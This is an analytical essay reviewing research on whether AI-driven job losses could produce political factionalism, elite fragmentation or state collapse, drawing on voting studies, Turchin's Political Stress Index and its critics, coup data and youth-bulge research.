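Early studies have produced conflicting results on whether workers more exposed to AI are more likely to support the radical or populist right. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* measured exposure by comparing the capabilities described in AI patents with the tasks in each occupation. Using survey data from 26 European countries, it found higher support for the radical right in more exposed occupations. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* combined surveys and experiments in western Europe and found that workers in exposed occupations were less likely to support the populist right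 or the left, less supportive of redistribution, and more likely to support the mainstream right.

Differences in the countries studied and in how exposure was measured may explain part of the disagreement. More importantly, workers can be exposed to AI without being displaced by it. An accountant in a highly exposed occupation may still be well paid and unharmed by AI, with some reason to expect to benefit from it. That accountant's vote is weak evidence of what they would do after a year without work.

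Fear of job losses may have political effects before the losses happen. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* describes research by Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs, published in 2026. In survey data from more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries, those who thought AI destroyed jobs were less satisfied with democracy and less politically active. In experiments the researchers then ran in Britain and the United States, people who read about a future where AI replaces workers reported less trust in democratic institutions and less willingness to engage politically with AI than people who read about one where it creates jobs.

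These experiments strengthen the case that the belief causes the distrust, though they show the effect only while people are completing a questionnaire. They fit the rest of the argument less well, because uncompromising blocs need people who take part in politics, and the participants were withdrawing from it.

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) found a similar distrust among 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. People who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry were more inclined to see the political system as "rigged". The connection was strongest among those who valued their work more for its purpose, companionship or status than for the pay. These are survey correlations, and general pessimism may well explain both views. But if AI does cause this distrust, a generous basic income would not remove all of it.

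### Would parties divide over AI?

Distrust becomes factionalism only if politicians organise around it, and so far they have had little reason to. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who saw no political message, 66 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene, and 45 per cent said they would sign a petition. These results suggest that a politician who took up the issue should have found plenty of support.

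The researchers then showed randomly chosen participants an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation by a fictitious politician. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points. But the optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign a petition by about three points. Overall, political messages reduced mobilisation and drew people away from the more extreme petitions. Each message had the most effect on people who had previously leaned the other way, so opinions moved closer together.

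This is the most direct evidence against the third step, but it has limits. The survey used a fictitious politician, who has no followers, and people may respond very differently when their own party's leader names an enemy. Only about 3 per cent of participants signed a petition. The survey also predates most of the public argument over data centres.

Parties can also fight over the consequences of automation through other issues, such as immigration. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5 per cent of respondents expected AI to replace workers' skills and hurt jobs and wages, while 33.5 per cent expected it to complement workers. The pessimists favoured taxing and regulating AI. They also favoured restricting immigration, possibly because they saw newcomers as more competition for scarce jobs. Immigration already divides parties in many democracies.

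Robots may have affected American politics without becoming a prominent campaign issue. Frey and colleagues cite a 2014 poll of out-of-work Americans aged 25 to 54, in which 35 per cent named technology as a reason they were out of work, slightly more than the 32 per cent who named jobs going overseas. Yet Trump barely mentioned technology in 2016 and campaigned on bringing back jobs in mining and manufacturing. A forecaster who looked only for an anti-robot party would have missed any such effect. The same could be true of AI, so voters' lack of interest in AI as an issue is only partly reassuring.

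### Attacks on executives and officials

A few people have already turned to violence. In April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Outside the company's headquarters, police arrested a 20-year-old Texan who was carrying kerosene, a manifesto about human extinction and a list of AI executives' addresses. A few days earlier, someone had fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data centre, and left a note that read "No Data Centers".

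Some terrorism researchers see such attacks as early signs of a broader danger, arguing that AI can create the conditions for political violence even if attackers never use it. People may lose jobs and see the profits go to a few companies. They may conclude that governments cannot control AI, or are using it against them through surveillance. Others may suffer personally, as when a chatbot encourages a relative's delusions.

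AI supposedly differs from earlier technologies because nobody seems responsible for the harm. If an algorithm rejects a benefits claim, the claimant can't easily find a person who made the decision. People then direct their anger at whoever is visible, such as an executive or a local councillor, or at a building. Rapid change adds to the danger because retraining schemes and courts take years to adapt, and people who see no lawful remedy in the meantime are more likely to try an unlawful one.

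The claim about speed is the more convincing of the two. The lack of a culprit could just as well reduce factional conflict, since political movements usually need someone to oppose. Battiston and colleagues cite research by Borwein and colleagues, which found that automation and AI did not build support the way offshoring did for candidates who promised to protect workers.

These grievances are also too common to be a useful predictor of violence. Hundreds of millions of people share at least some of them, and only a handful have attacked anyone. Defenders of the argument reply, reasonably, that grievance was only meant to be a necessary condition for violence, but that doesn't make it useful for prediction.

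The attacks are also far from a civil war, which the task force counts only if it kills at least 1,000 people. They are poor evidence about job losses too, because the Altman suspect wrote about extinction and the Indianapolis note concerned a local building project.

HSToday's *Violence Against AI Has Started, and It is Following a Familiar Pattern*, by the security scholar Russell Lundberg, takes the attacks seriously but argues that organisation usually prevents violence, at least at first. When New York's taxi and rideshare drivers faced competition from driverless cars, their 28,000-member union pushed until the state withdrew a proposal to allow robotaxis and the city let a testing permit lapse. Lundberg worries more about people with no such way to press their demands, including white-collar workers, who have almost no unions. He expects the serious danger to come years later, when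 a movement unites scattered grievances and turns them against the whole system, as anarchists did in the late nineteenth century.

Automation may weaken some of the organisations that now absorb conflict. In a separate paper on 15 western European countries between 2002 and 2018, Anelli and his co-authors found that union density fell in regions with more exposure to robots, as jobs moved from heavily unionised industries to less unionised ones. The first step of the argument may therefore help cause the last, in which institutions stop containing the conflict. AI might weaken unions less, because office workers are less unionised to begin with.

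### The American votes of November 2026

Elections are the largest channel for grievances, and in November 2026 Americans used them to oppose data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reported CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states to restrict data centre construction. Voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

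In the 2026 congressional elections, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity costs and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The firm expects the new Democratic Congress to hold hearings and issue subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI decided few races outside some local contests. It also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups that favoured safety rules did well. It concluded that strong legislation had become much more likely, although it would still need President Trump's signature.

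This is encouraging because people who were angry about AI won something by voting, which gives them a reason to vote again. Candidates of both parties also took up the same complaints, so AI did not become one party's issue, and the country is unlikely to split into factions over it while the parties agree.

However, the votes on data centres are a weak test of the argument about job losses. A town that doesn't want a data centre can largely settle the grievance by refusing permission, but a ballot measure can't restore an accountant's lost career. A national response to displacement would have to raise taxes, pay benefits or slow down profitable companies, and each of these would create losers who could oppose it in elections and in court. The mass job losses that would put elections under serious strain had also not yet happened.

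We also cannot tell whether the ballot measures prevented any violence. At most, they show that voters could still express this kind of anger through elections in a country that the Center for Systemic Peace had coded as factional for a decade.

### How far protest is from factionalism

The factionalism code describes how a country's main political groups treat one another, and voter anger is only one possible cause of hostility between them. If a radical-right party gains several points among workers who fear automation, it may join a coalition, moderate, or lose those votes at the next election. In each case the country's code stays the same, because it changes only when the main national blocs stop compromising with one another. A firebombing by one person acting alone is even less likely to change the code, because the attacker doesn't belong to a bloc.

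Studies of automation provide reasonably good evidence that losing work to machines can make people angry, and that angry people sometimes riot and more often vote for political outsiders. There is less evidence that this leads parties to form rigid blocs. No study follows a country from automation to factionalism, and the one experiment designed to politicise AI brought people closer together. Losing a tenth of white-collar jobs would probably produce some unusual election results in most rich democracies, but would be unlikely to make many of them factional within three years.

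Job displacement poses a greater risk where rival political blocs already exist, because a small group of displaced voters can decide which side governs and each side has an incentive to blame the other for the lost jobs. AI is therefore more likely to deepen or prolong factionalism than to create it. But most research on how job displacement affects politics comes from rich countries, and it may not apply to the poor partial democracies where factionalism has been most dangerous. Those countries have fewer jobs exposed to AI, and their voters may have less influence over what parties do. Factionalism there may depend less on job displacement than on how AI affects the people who hold or seek power.

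## Elite fragmentation and the surplus of graduates

A government can usually survive angry crowds as long as its generals, ministers and party bosses stay loyal. Elite fragmentation is therefore an obvious predictor to examine when asking whether AI-driven economic change could lead to state collapse. The term refers to division among the people who hold or seek power that is deep enough to impair joint rule. But writers on elite conflict can mean at least three things by it, and we can infer little about the others from evidence about one.

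The first is a split inside a ruling coalition. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Milan Svolik defines a ruling coalition as the people who support a dictator and, together with him, hold enough power for the regime to survive. Outsiders rarely see a split until it has succeeded, so researchers mostly measure splits by recording who removed each leader.

Elite overproduction occurs when more people expect high-status positions than there are positions available. Researchers look for it by counting law students, rich households or government jobs. Those who miss out may have no power or personal ties to government.

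Polarisation between parties is hostility among rival politicians, and it can be high even when all of a country's graduates find work. *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025) measures this hostility by using large language models to analyse members' speeches. According to the paper, there is not yet systematic evidence of how much hostility it takes to destabilise a democracy. This kind of conflict is the closest to the factionalism in the task force's model.

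### How autocrats lose power

The best evidence on elite conflict concerns ruling coalitions. Svolik identified 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and could establish how 303 of them fell. Regime insiders removed 205 of the 303, or 68 per cent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

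Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. He leaves out rulers who died naturally or left through an election, a vote of a ruling body or a hereditary succession. His categories also separate events that often happen together. For example, he counts the fall of Nicolae Ceaușescu in Romania in 1989 as an uprising, but it succeeded after the army refused to go on using force against the protesters.

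He argues that betrayals are so common because no court or other outside authority can enforce a bargain between a dictator and his allies. The allies' only real deterrent against a dictator who starts taking more than his share of power is the threat to replace him, and they often can't see what he is doing until it is too late. Regular meetings of a politburo or ruling council help because they make a power grab easier to spot. Unemployment plays no direct part in this account, so AI would have to act by changing what the coalition has to share out.

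Removing a leader also often leaves the regime in place. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz studied 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 and found that only about 45 per cent of leadership changes brought a change of regime. When Islamists assassinated Anwar Sadat of Egypt, Hosni Mubarak took over from within the same inner circle and the regime survived. In monarchies, about 5 per cent of rulers lost power in a given year, compared with about 2 per cent of regimes. Even when a regime ends, a working state usually remains, and Geddes and colleagues code countries without a central government separately. Svolik's 68 per cent is therefore only weak evidence about what destroys states, although it is strong evidence about what threatens dictators.

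The figure may also be out of date. SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street* reports that the share of autocrats ousted by revolts tripled after the Cold War, from 4 to 12 per cent, while coups declined. The share reached a quarter in 2010–2012, though those years include the Arab uprisings. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, attribute part of the decline in coups to changes in Western foreign policy. Revolts probably matter more now than Svolik's totals suggest, although regime insiders still determine how many succeed.

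### From population growth to surplus elites

The theory behind elite overproduction began with population. Jack Goldstone, later the lead author of the task force's main paper, wanted to know why revolutions came in waves, such as those of the mid-seventeenth century and the decades around 1800. He was looking for a common cause of the government money trouble, elite quarrels and popular revolts that occurred in many countries at once. Goldstone (2017) recalls in *Demographic Structural Theory* that he found his answer by chance while teaching on a demography course. Population had grown substantially in the half-century before every major revolution or rebellion he checked between 1500 and 1900, but had hardly grown during the long quiet periods.

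Jack Goldstone's 1991 book, *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World*, describes how population growth could destabilise farming societies. More people meant higher rents and lower wages, and many of the poor moved to cities, where they were easier to organise. Prices rose faster than traditional taxes, so the state ran short of money. Meanwhile, some families grew rich and wanted offices and honours, but the state could not afford to create more of them. Competition for these positions helps to explain why the English civil war of the 1640s divided people of the same region, class and even family.

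Peter Turchin adapted this structural-demographic theory to industrial countries. *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability* (Turchin, 2013) starts with an oversupply of workers, which makes wages fall behind economic output. Employers keep the difference, more people become rich, and the larger elite competes for a limited number of top positions. Some of the losers become what he calls counter-elites, radicals who turn against a system that has shut them out.

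### The Political Stress Index

Goldstone combined these pressures in a single number, and Turchin revised it. His version, often called the Political Stress Index and written Ψ, multiplies three parts:

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

- Mass mobilisation potential is MMP = (1/w) × (N_urb/N) × A₂₀₋₂₉. Here w is the typical wage divided by GDP per head, N_urb/N is the share of the population living in cities, and A₂₀₋₂₉ is the share aged 20 to 29.
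- Elite mobilisation potential is EMP = (1/ε) × E/(sN). Here ε is average elite income divided by GDP per head, E is the number of elites, N is the population and s is the number of government employees per person, so that sN is the number of government jobs.
- State fiscal distress is SFD = (Y/G) × D, where Y is public debt, G is GDP and D is public distrust of the state.

Because the index multiplies its three parts, a 20 per cent rise in each raises the index by 73 per cent (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.728). Their average would rise by only 20 per cent. The level of the index has no meaning by itself, and Turchin uses it only to follow changes over time.

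Multiplying the pressures implies that they reinforce one another. Hungry crowds and frustrated leaders need each other, and both do better against a bankrupt government. This is plausible, but Turchin writes that he assumes it, and Stachowiak and Pasek (2025), in *Political Stress Index of Poland*, note that multiplication is "not the only choice". Multiplication gives the three parts equal weight, and it makes the index zero for any state without debt, however miserable its people. The United States had its worst political breakdown, the Civil War, without a fiscal crisis in the years before it, so Turchin had to hold the fiscal part constant in his study of that period.

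Chile offers some support for multiplying the pressures together. *Squeezed from the top*, which applies the theory to Chile, estimates that tension among elites rose before the 1973 coup and before the mass protests of 2019. In the 1980s, the population and the public finances were under pressure without that tension, and the decade's protests did not change the country's institutions. According to the study, it is too early to draw a conclusion, and three episodes in one country could fit many formulas.

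### Who counted the elites?

The elite part of the index has a more basic weakness. Turchin had few direct counts of elites, so he calculated them from wages:

ε = (1 − λw)/e and de/dt = μ₀(w₀ − w)/w

Here e is the elite share of the population and λ is the share of people who work. The left-hand equation divides whatever the workers don't receive among the elites. In the right-hand equation, the elite grows whenever the relative wage w is below a reference level w₀, at a speed set by μ₀. Because a larger elite also means less income for each member, e enters the index twice. A 20 per cent increase in elites therefore raises EMP by 44 per cent, without any direct measure of whether they feel frustrated.

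Georgescu (2023), in *The structural-demographic theory revisited*, replaced the calculated figures for elites in Turchin's model with real American data. In the model, elite incomes peaked around 1987 and then fell steeply, but the actual share of national income going to the richest fifth of households kept rising. Turchin's version of the index climbed steeply after 2010, whereas Georgescu's stayed flat with figures for rich households and mostly flat with figures for law students and law graduates' pay. Georgescu concluded that elite overproduction had not predicted American instability.

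This seriously weakens the index as evidence, but weakens the idea behind it less. The richest fifth can prosper as a group while a large minority of ambitious people fail. Turchin expects this, since he argues that competition lets a few winners pull away from the rest, but an index built on average elite income can't detect it.

For Poland, Stachowiak and Pasek found that the index, using calculated elite numbers, rose to a peak as communism fell, but it also implied that 93 per cent of Poles belonged to the elite. Something in the calculation other than the number of elites evidently tracked Polish discontent. Stachowiak and Pasek suggest that the variable captures resentment over low pay that had built up over many years.

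The same equations show that the index gives little guidance about AI. Suppose AI raises output while wages stay the same, so that w falls from 1 to 0.9 in a country where a tenth of the people are elites and half the population works. Mass mobilisation potential rises by 11 per cent. But business owners keep the extra output, so average elite income rises by 10 per cent relative to GDP per head, and elite mobilisation potential falls by 9 per cent. The index as a whole therefore rises by only about 1 per cent.

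How far the index rises depends on μ₀. Turchin set it at 0.002 for the nineteenth century and 0.1 for the twentieth, and Stachowiak and Pasek found little explanation for the choice. After three years, the index is 2 per cent above its starting point with the lower value and 80 per cent above it with the higher one. Nobody knows which value is right for an economy with advanced AI. In both cases, the increase comes from people getting rich and joining the elite, and the calculation doesn't include graduates who lose their jobs.

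### Turchin's case that AI is different

Writing about AI after the release of ChatGPT, Turchin argues that the political effects of a technology depend on how much power its victims have. Between 1900 and 1960, engines replaced most American horses, whose number fell from 21 million to 3 million, and the horses had no power to resist. Men without degrees had more power than horses, but they lost much of it as unions weakened and the main parties turned to educated and wealthy voters. Without leaders of their own, they could do little more than vote for outsiders such as Donald Trump.

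Turchin expects AI to be more destabilising than earlier automation because it threatens the jobs of people with advanced degrees, who have the skills and connections to organise. He worries most about law graduates. A law degree is the surest route to American political office for anyone who isn't very rich, and Robespierre, Lenin and Castro were all lawyers. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 in 2010. Their starting salaries also split into two groups, with about a quarter of reported salaries near $190,000, about half near $60,000 and almost none in between. Many of the lower-paid graduates owed $160,000 or more. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 per cent of legal work, and he expects a "huge destabilizing shock" over roughly a decade.

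The claim about organisation is the strongest part of this argument. A thousand unemployed lawyers could run a better campaign than a thousand people chosen at random. The list of revolutionaries is weaker evidence. If law is the usual path into politics, lawyers will be common among leaders of every kind, including those who defend the existing order, and Turchin's own list also includes Lincoln and Gandhi. The 44 per cent figure measures exposure, not job losses. Clients might buy more legal work if it became cheaper, and even a large loss of tasks need not leave graduates with what Turchin calls "no employment prospects".

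Turchin's comparison with horses also raises a problem for his argument. Professionals have power partly because they are hard to replace. Turchin blames the stagnant pay of workers without degrees mainly on their loss of bargaining power, and AI could weaken lawyers' bargaining power too. Lawyers would then lose influence just as they acquired a grievance. They would keep their education and contacts, but it is hard to say how much these would matter without a position.

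In *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), the RAND researcher Timothy Heath expects democracies to have particular trouble with surplus elites because they can't purge or repress them as autocracies do. Rival groups may use courts and other institutions against each other. This could plausibly lead to democratic breakdown, though not necessarily to state collapse.

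Heath also reports, crediting Turchin and Goldstone, that about 75 per cent of past societies in this predicament suffered civil war, revolution or some other political collapse. That percentage depends on which societies the researchers chose, and historians are much more likely to notice surplus elites before a revolution than in a century without one. Hoyer et al. (2025) examine societies that came under these pressures, saw the first violence and then recovered through major reforms, so even a well-documented build-up does not make collapse inevitable.

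### Mounk's objection

In *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, Yascha Mounk argues that Turchin's whole thesis is confused and, for the United States, false. He says Turchin uses "elite" sometimes for people with high incomes or degrees and sometimes for holders of rare positions such as elected office. Mounk tests the thesis separately under each meaning.

If the elite means graduates in general, Mounk sees no sign that America has too many. Median household income was $80,610 overall, $117,600 for people with a bachelor's degree and $172,100 for those with a professional degree. Heath objects that more than half of American graduates are in jobs below their qualifications even ten years after leaving college. But Mounk is concerned with change, and he cites the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's finding that such underemployment is no more common than it was three decades ago, which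 makes it a poor explanation for new instability.

If the elite means professors, famous novelists and senators, America has too many candidates, but Mounk replies that it always has. Those who fail can find decent work elsewhere, and they don't resemble the people behind the country's recent upheavals. Most of Trump's new supporters are working-class voters, and his allies Steve Bannon and Kash Patel have little in common with a historian who can't find a university post.

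Turchin does not seem to have answered Mounk directly. His figures on lawyers could support a partial reply, since a median for professionals of all ages can hide a bad market for new ones. But that market partly corrected itself: Georgescu's data show that law school enrolment fell relative to population after 2009, and that by 2019 law graduates' incomes were 54 per cent above their level before the financial crisis. Turchin could also define a counter-elite as anyone with blocked ambitions, which would cover Bannon. But that definition would also cover almost every politician who has lost an election, so no evidence could count against the theory.

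Mounk has the stronger argument about the America of the early 2020s. His case is less secure for an economy transformed by AI, because it relies on disappointed graduates finding other work. He suggests that an aspiring writer or professor can become an advertising executive, a nonprofit worker or an assistant dean. These are also office jobs, and AI could reduce demand for all of them at once. Mounk accepts that frustrated graduates are dangerous when suitable work is scarce across most fields. A sudden shock would also leave no time for the kind of correction that followed 2009, because students already in law school would still graduate with debt.

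### Graduates without collapse, and collapse without graduates

South Korea had a much worse surplus of graduates than the United States. Literacy rose from 22 per cent in 1945 to 88 per cent in 1970, and Mounk cites the political scientist Samuel Huntington's estimate that in 1960 the law schools produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could absorb. That year, student-led protests drove President Syngman Rhee from office, and in 1961 army officers overthrew the elected government that followed. Graduates who could not find suitable work may well have contributed to both regime crises, but the state survived and became more effective under military rule.

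Poland had a large generation of people in their twenties around 2006 but saw no revolt. Stachowiak and Pasek think emigration is one reason. Poland had joined the European Union in 2004, and the share of emigrants who were in their twenties rose from 20 per cent to over 40 per cent. A worldwide fall in demand for graduates would make emigrating for work harder, since cities such as London and Berlin would also have fewer vacancies.

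States have also collapsed without a surplus of frustrated graduates playing any obvious part. Few Somalis had been to university when armed movements, organised largely by clan, brought down Siad Barre's government in 1991. Pyramid schemes set off Albania's crisis in 1997, and an earthquake set off Haiti's in 2010. The Soviet Union had many educated people, but its final crisis was a split among its top leaders.

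Surplus graduates could still contribute to a crisis, because a predictor can raise the odds of one without being necessary or sufficient for it. But in the one large statistical test, which Goldstone and colleagues ran when they built the task force's model, the share of adults with post-secondary education did not improve the forecasts. The test was rough, because it measured only the supply of graduates and not the jobs open to them.

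Within a few years, AI could change the number of graduates without suitable work, but the evidence linking a surplus of such graduates to state collapse is weak. The evidence linking collapse to splits inside ruling coalitions is better, but AI would affect those splits only indirectly.

### Losing a career and being shut out of power

Much of the historical evidence concerns people who wanted public office. Turchin's formula compares the number of elites with the number of government jobs, and the English gentry Goldstone studied were competing for places that the Crown controlled. Those who were refused had a clear reason to fight the state. An accountant who loses a job to software would blame an employer, a technology company or nobody in particular, rather than the state.

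Exclusion also tends to be collective and lasting. Geddes and colleagues note that ethnic groups shut out of a regime's benefits have often had a motive to overthrow it. Each member can see that effort won't help while the same people rule. In communist Poland, according to Stachowiak and Pasek, people could neither enter the real elite nor influence the government. This fed the discontent of the 1980s, even though there was no surplus of elites. By contrast, dismissed professionals in a democracy can still vote, sue and stand for office. They also come from every ethnic group and both parties, which makes it harder to unite them against a common enemy.

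Lost status could nevertheless become a political grievance if people blamed the government for it, which is more likely where the state is the main employer of graduates. If a government that has long hired most graduates replaced clerks with software, or could no longer afford to pay them, losing a career would be nearly the same as losing a place in the system. Heath notes that some countries, including China, use state employment to keep educated people content. He also sees a danger in this, because it gives people more reason to fight for control of the state.

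Age also matters. By late 2026, American evidence pointed to slower hiring, with young people falling behind, rather than mass dismissals. AI was therefore keeping people from entering professions rather than forcing them out. These young people resemble Turchin's blocked aspirants more closely than a dismissed law partner does, and they have fewer family obligations to hold them back. But they have less of the money, contacts and experience of running things that supposedly made displaced professionals dangerous.

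### New fortunes

AI could also divide elites by making some people very rich. These newly rich people would fit Turchin's main historical example better than unemployed lawyers do. In his model of the northern states before the Civil War, the newcomers to the elite were mostly urban craftsmen who had become successful manufacturers. They grew from about 1 per cent of the urban population to 2 per cent by 1860, and competition for government posts intensified even though the number of federal employees per head had roughly doubled. These percentages again come from the model's calculations, so they deserve little trust. But the idea that newly rich people seek political power and the established elite resists them does not depend on the equations.

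In a democracy, such a rivalry would mostly play out through donations, lobbying and media ownership. The AI industry's campaign groups did poorly in an early test, the American elections of November 2026. A rich new elite could still make politics more factional if two hostile parties came to depend on different groups of rich backers. So far, though, candidates of both parties have campaigned on complaints about AI.

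Autocracies have fewer ways to absorb newcomers to the elite. A dictator shares power with allies because he needs the resources they bring. If AI made data centres or computing firms more valuable than land, oil or state factories, the old allies would have less to offer and the new owners would expect a larger share of power. Svolik's account implies that this shift would be dangerous, because nobody can guarantee a new power-sharing deal and the old allies may prefer to rebel while they still can.

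Elites rarely win such a contest with money alone. According to *Paths to Power*, Al Majalla's review of a later book by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, coups seldom defend the interests of economic elites. A ruler can arrest a technology billionaire who has no allies in the army more easily than accommodate him. The largest AI fortunes are in the United States and China, two of the states least likely to lose control of their territory. AI fortunes would be smaller in a poor autocracy, but rival ministers might still fight over a single data centre contract or a new source of electricity.

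## Youth unemployment and large young populations

Most young people who cannot find work want a steady wage and never expected to join an elite. In poor countries, they far outnumber the steady jobs. Governments and aid agencies have long worried that idle young men are easy recruits for rebels, and have paid for training schemes and public works partly for that reason. AI could leave more young people idle, since by late 2026 the clearest sign of any effect on American employment was slower hiring of people starting their careers.

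### What the different measures count

A youth bulge is a high share of people aged about 15 to 24 in the adult population. A country can have one even when almost all of its young people work. AI cannot create one within a few years, because everyone who will turn 15 in that time has already been born.

The youth unemployment rate is the share of the young labour force who have no work, are looking for it and could start. The labour force excludes students who aren't looking for work, so the rate is easy to misread as a share of all young people. If half of a country's young people are in the labour force and the rate is 20 per cent, one young person in ten is unemployed.

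The New York Fed calls graduates underemployed if their jobs typically do not require a degree, while other statisticians often use the term for people who want more hours. Unemployment among graduates is a separate figure. In poor countries it can be higher than unemployment among people with little schooling, because a graduate's family may be able to support a long job search that a labourer's family could not.

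Unemployment is a poor measure of hardship in the countries most at risk. The International Labour Organization counts anyone who worked for more than an hour in a short reference period as employed, and that includes a man in Monrovia who sold phone credit for one afternoon. Without benefits or savings, most people have to do some work like this, so recorded unemployment can be low in very poor places.

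Surveys are also scarcest there. *Youth Unemployment, Education and Political Instability* (Azeng and Yogo, 2015) covers 40 developing countries from 1991 to 2009, but has only 421 of a possible 760 yearly observations. Chile, Mexico and Thailand had data for all 19 years, while Gabon, Haiti, Liberia, Niger, Senegal and Sierra Leone each had data for only one. Liberia and Sierra Leone both fought civil wars in that period, so a study of unemployment and violence has almost no data on two of the cases that matter most.

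### Young populations and armed conflict

Ages are much easier to count than jobs, so the research on large young populations is better than the research on youth unemployment. Urdal (2006), *A Clash of Generations*, studied the outbreak of armed conflicts across countries between 1950 and 2000. Urdal (2012), a review for the United Nations with the same title, reports that the risk of conflict rose by more than 4 per cent for each percentage point added to the youth share of the adult population, after allowing for development, democracy and past conflict. Countries where that share was above 35 per cent had about two and a half times the risk of a typical rich country, where the share was 15 per cent in 2000. Forty-four developing countries had reached the higher level.

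These conflicts counted if they caused at least 25 battle deaths in a year, which is far below the task force's threshold for a civil war. Most of them never threatened the state.

The result also depends on how researchers measure a youth bulge. Two well-known studies of civil war, by Fearon and Laitin and by Collier and Hoeffler, found no effect when they measured young people as a share of the whole population, children included. Suppose one country has 40 children, 20 young people and 40 older adults, and another has 20 children, 20 young people and 60 older adults. Young people are a fifth of the population in both, but they are a third of the adults in the first country and a quarter in the second. Urdal argues that the adult share is the right measure because young people compete for jobs and influence with their elders, not with small children. That is a good reason, but the finding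 is less solid because it depends on the choice of denominator.

*Youth Bulges and Civil Conflict* comes closer to showing cause and effect. The study used birth-year droughts in sub-Saharan Africa to isolate the effect of a cohort's size, because droughts change how many children are born and survive for reasons unconnected with politics fifteen years later. A 1 per cent increase in the number of people aged 15 to 19 raised the chance of a new low-intensity conflict by 1.2 percentage points. This effect is suspiciously large for such a small change, and much larger than Urdal's. Drought may also damage the health and schooling of the children who survive it, which could affect the risk of conflict separately from their number.

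Other tests found little or nothing. According to Urdal, large numbers of young men did not make disorder more likely in 55 major cities in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa between 1960 and 2006, although one would expect crowds of frustrated youths to matter in cities. A study of 175 states found that youth bulges were dangerous where the number of children was still growing fast, but not where birth rates had fallen sharply. Two measures of the youth bulge added nothing to the task force's forecasting model. Countries with young populations also tend to have high infant mortality, which the model already includes.

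Urdal found that long economic decline did not strengthen the link between youth bulges and armed conflict, though it should have if idleness were what made young populations dangerous. According to a Wilson Center summary of his results, economic growth altered the link between youth bulges and terrorism but not the link with riots. So the best evidence that young populations are risky offers only weak support for the idea that a shortage of jobs is the reason.

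### Unemployment and instability

The direct evidence on youth unemployment is weaker. Azeng and Yogo (2013), in *Youth Unemployment and Political Instability in Selected Developing Countries*, studied 24 countries between 1980 and 2010 and found that youth unemployment significantly raised the risk of instability. When they revised the paper two years later, using 40 countries, they concluded that the relationship was "not robust".

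In the revised paper, violence rose with youth unemployment, but the estimated effect varied almost sevenfold depending on which other conditions Azeng and Yogo included in the model. They found no reliable link between youth unemployment and coups, which is unsurprising because their data contain only three successful coups and seven failed ones.

They also used young people's share of all the unemployed instead of the youth unemployment rate. That share averaged 47 per cent, and it could be the same in a country with 4 per cent unemployment as in one with 30. On this measure, the Middle East and North Africa had the mildest problem of the four regions they studied, though they note that North Africa had the highest youth unemployment rates in the world.

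Azeng and Yogo suspect that youth unemployment is "the symptom rather than the illness", because slow growth, inflation and inequality contribute to both unemployment and unrest. If they are right, a forecast about AI needs to consider what causes the unemployment. If young people lost work to software while the economy grew and prices stayed stable, youth unemployment would rise without the conditions that usually accompany it. If they lost work in a recession, all of those conditions would be present.

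### Schooling without jobs before the Arab Spring

In *Why Was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?* (2012), Filipe Campante and Davin Chor argue that unrest becomes more likely when schooling grows faster than the number of good jobs for educated people. Average schooling more than doubled in Egypt and Tunisia between 1980 and 2010, but the number of such jobs did not keep up. Education makes people more able and willing to take part in politics, and people with poor jobs give up less by spending the day at a demonstration. In related work with international surveys, Campante and Chor found that people who earned less than their schooling would predict were more likely to protest.

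This theory fits the uprisings in Tunis and Cairo in early 2011, but it doesn't explain their timing as well, since the mismatch had existed for years. It was also developed after the uprisings it explains. Jordan and Morocco also had many educated young people without good jobs, and their monarchies survived. Urdal reports that a study of 120 countries between 1970 and 2000 found no sign that rapid growth in secondary or higher education increased the risk of armed conflict. Large numbers of young men increased the risk more where few of them had been to secondary school.

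These findings are compatible if graduates protest and people with little schooling are more likely to fight. AI exposure is concentrated among graduates, so an AI shock would be more likely to lead to protests than to armed rebellion.

### Why men without work may not rebel

The usual explanation for a link between unemployment and rebellion is opportunity cost, meaning what someone gives up by joining. If a militia offers a young man four dollars a day and he earns six as a builder, he will probably keep his job. If he loses that job, he may join. As jobs disappear, recruits become cheaper, so a rebel leader with a fixed budget can hire more of them.

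In *Do Working Men Rebel?* (2011), Eli Berman, Michael Callen, Joseph Felter and Jacob Shapiro tested whether areas with higher unemployment had more insurgent attacks, as the theory implies. They compared areas of Iraq, Afghanistan and the Philippines, where insurgents were already fighting. Areas with higher unemployment had fewer attacks on government and allied forces. Unemployment had no significant relationship with attacks that killed civilians.

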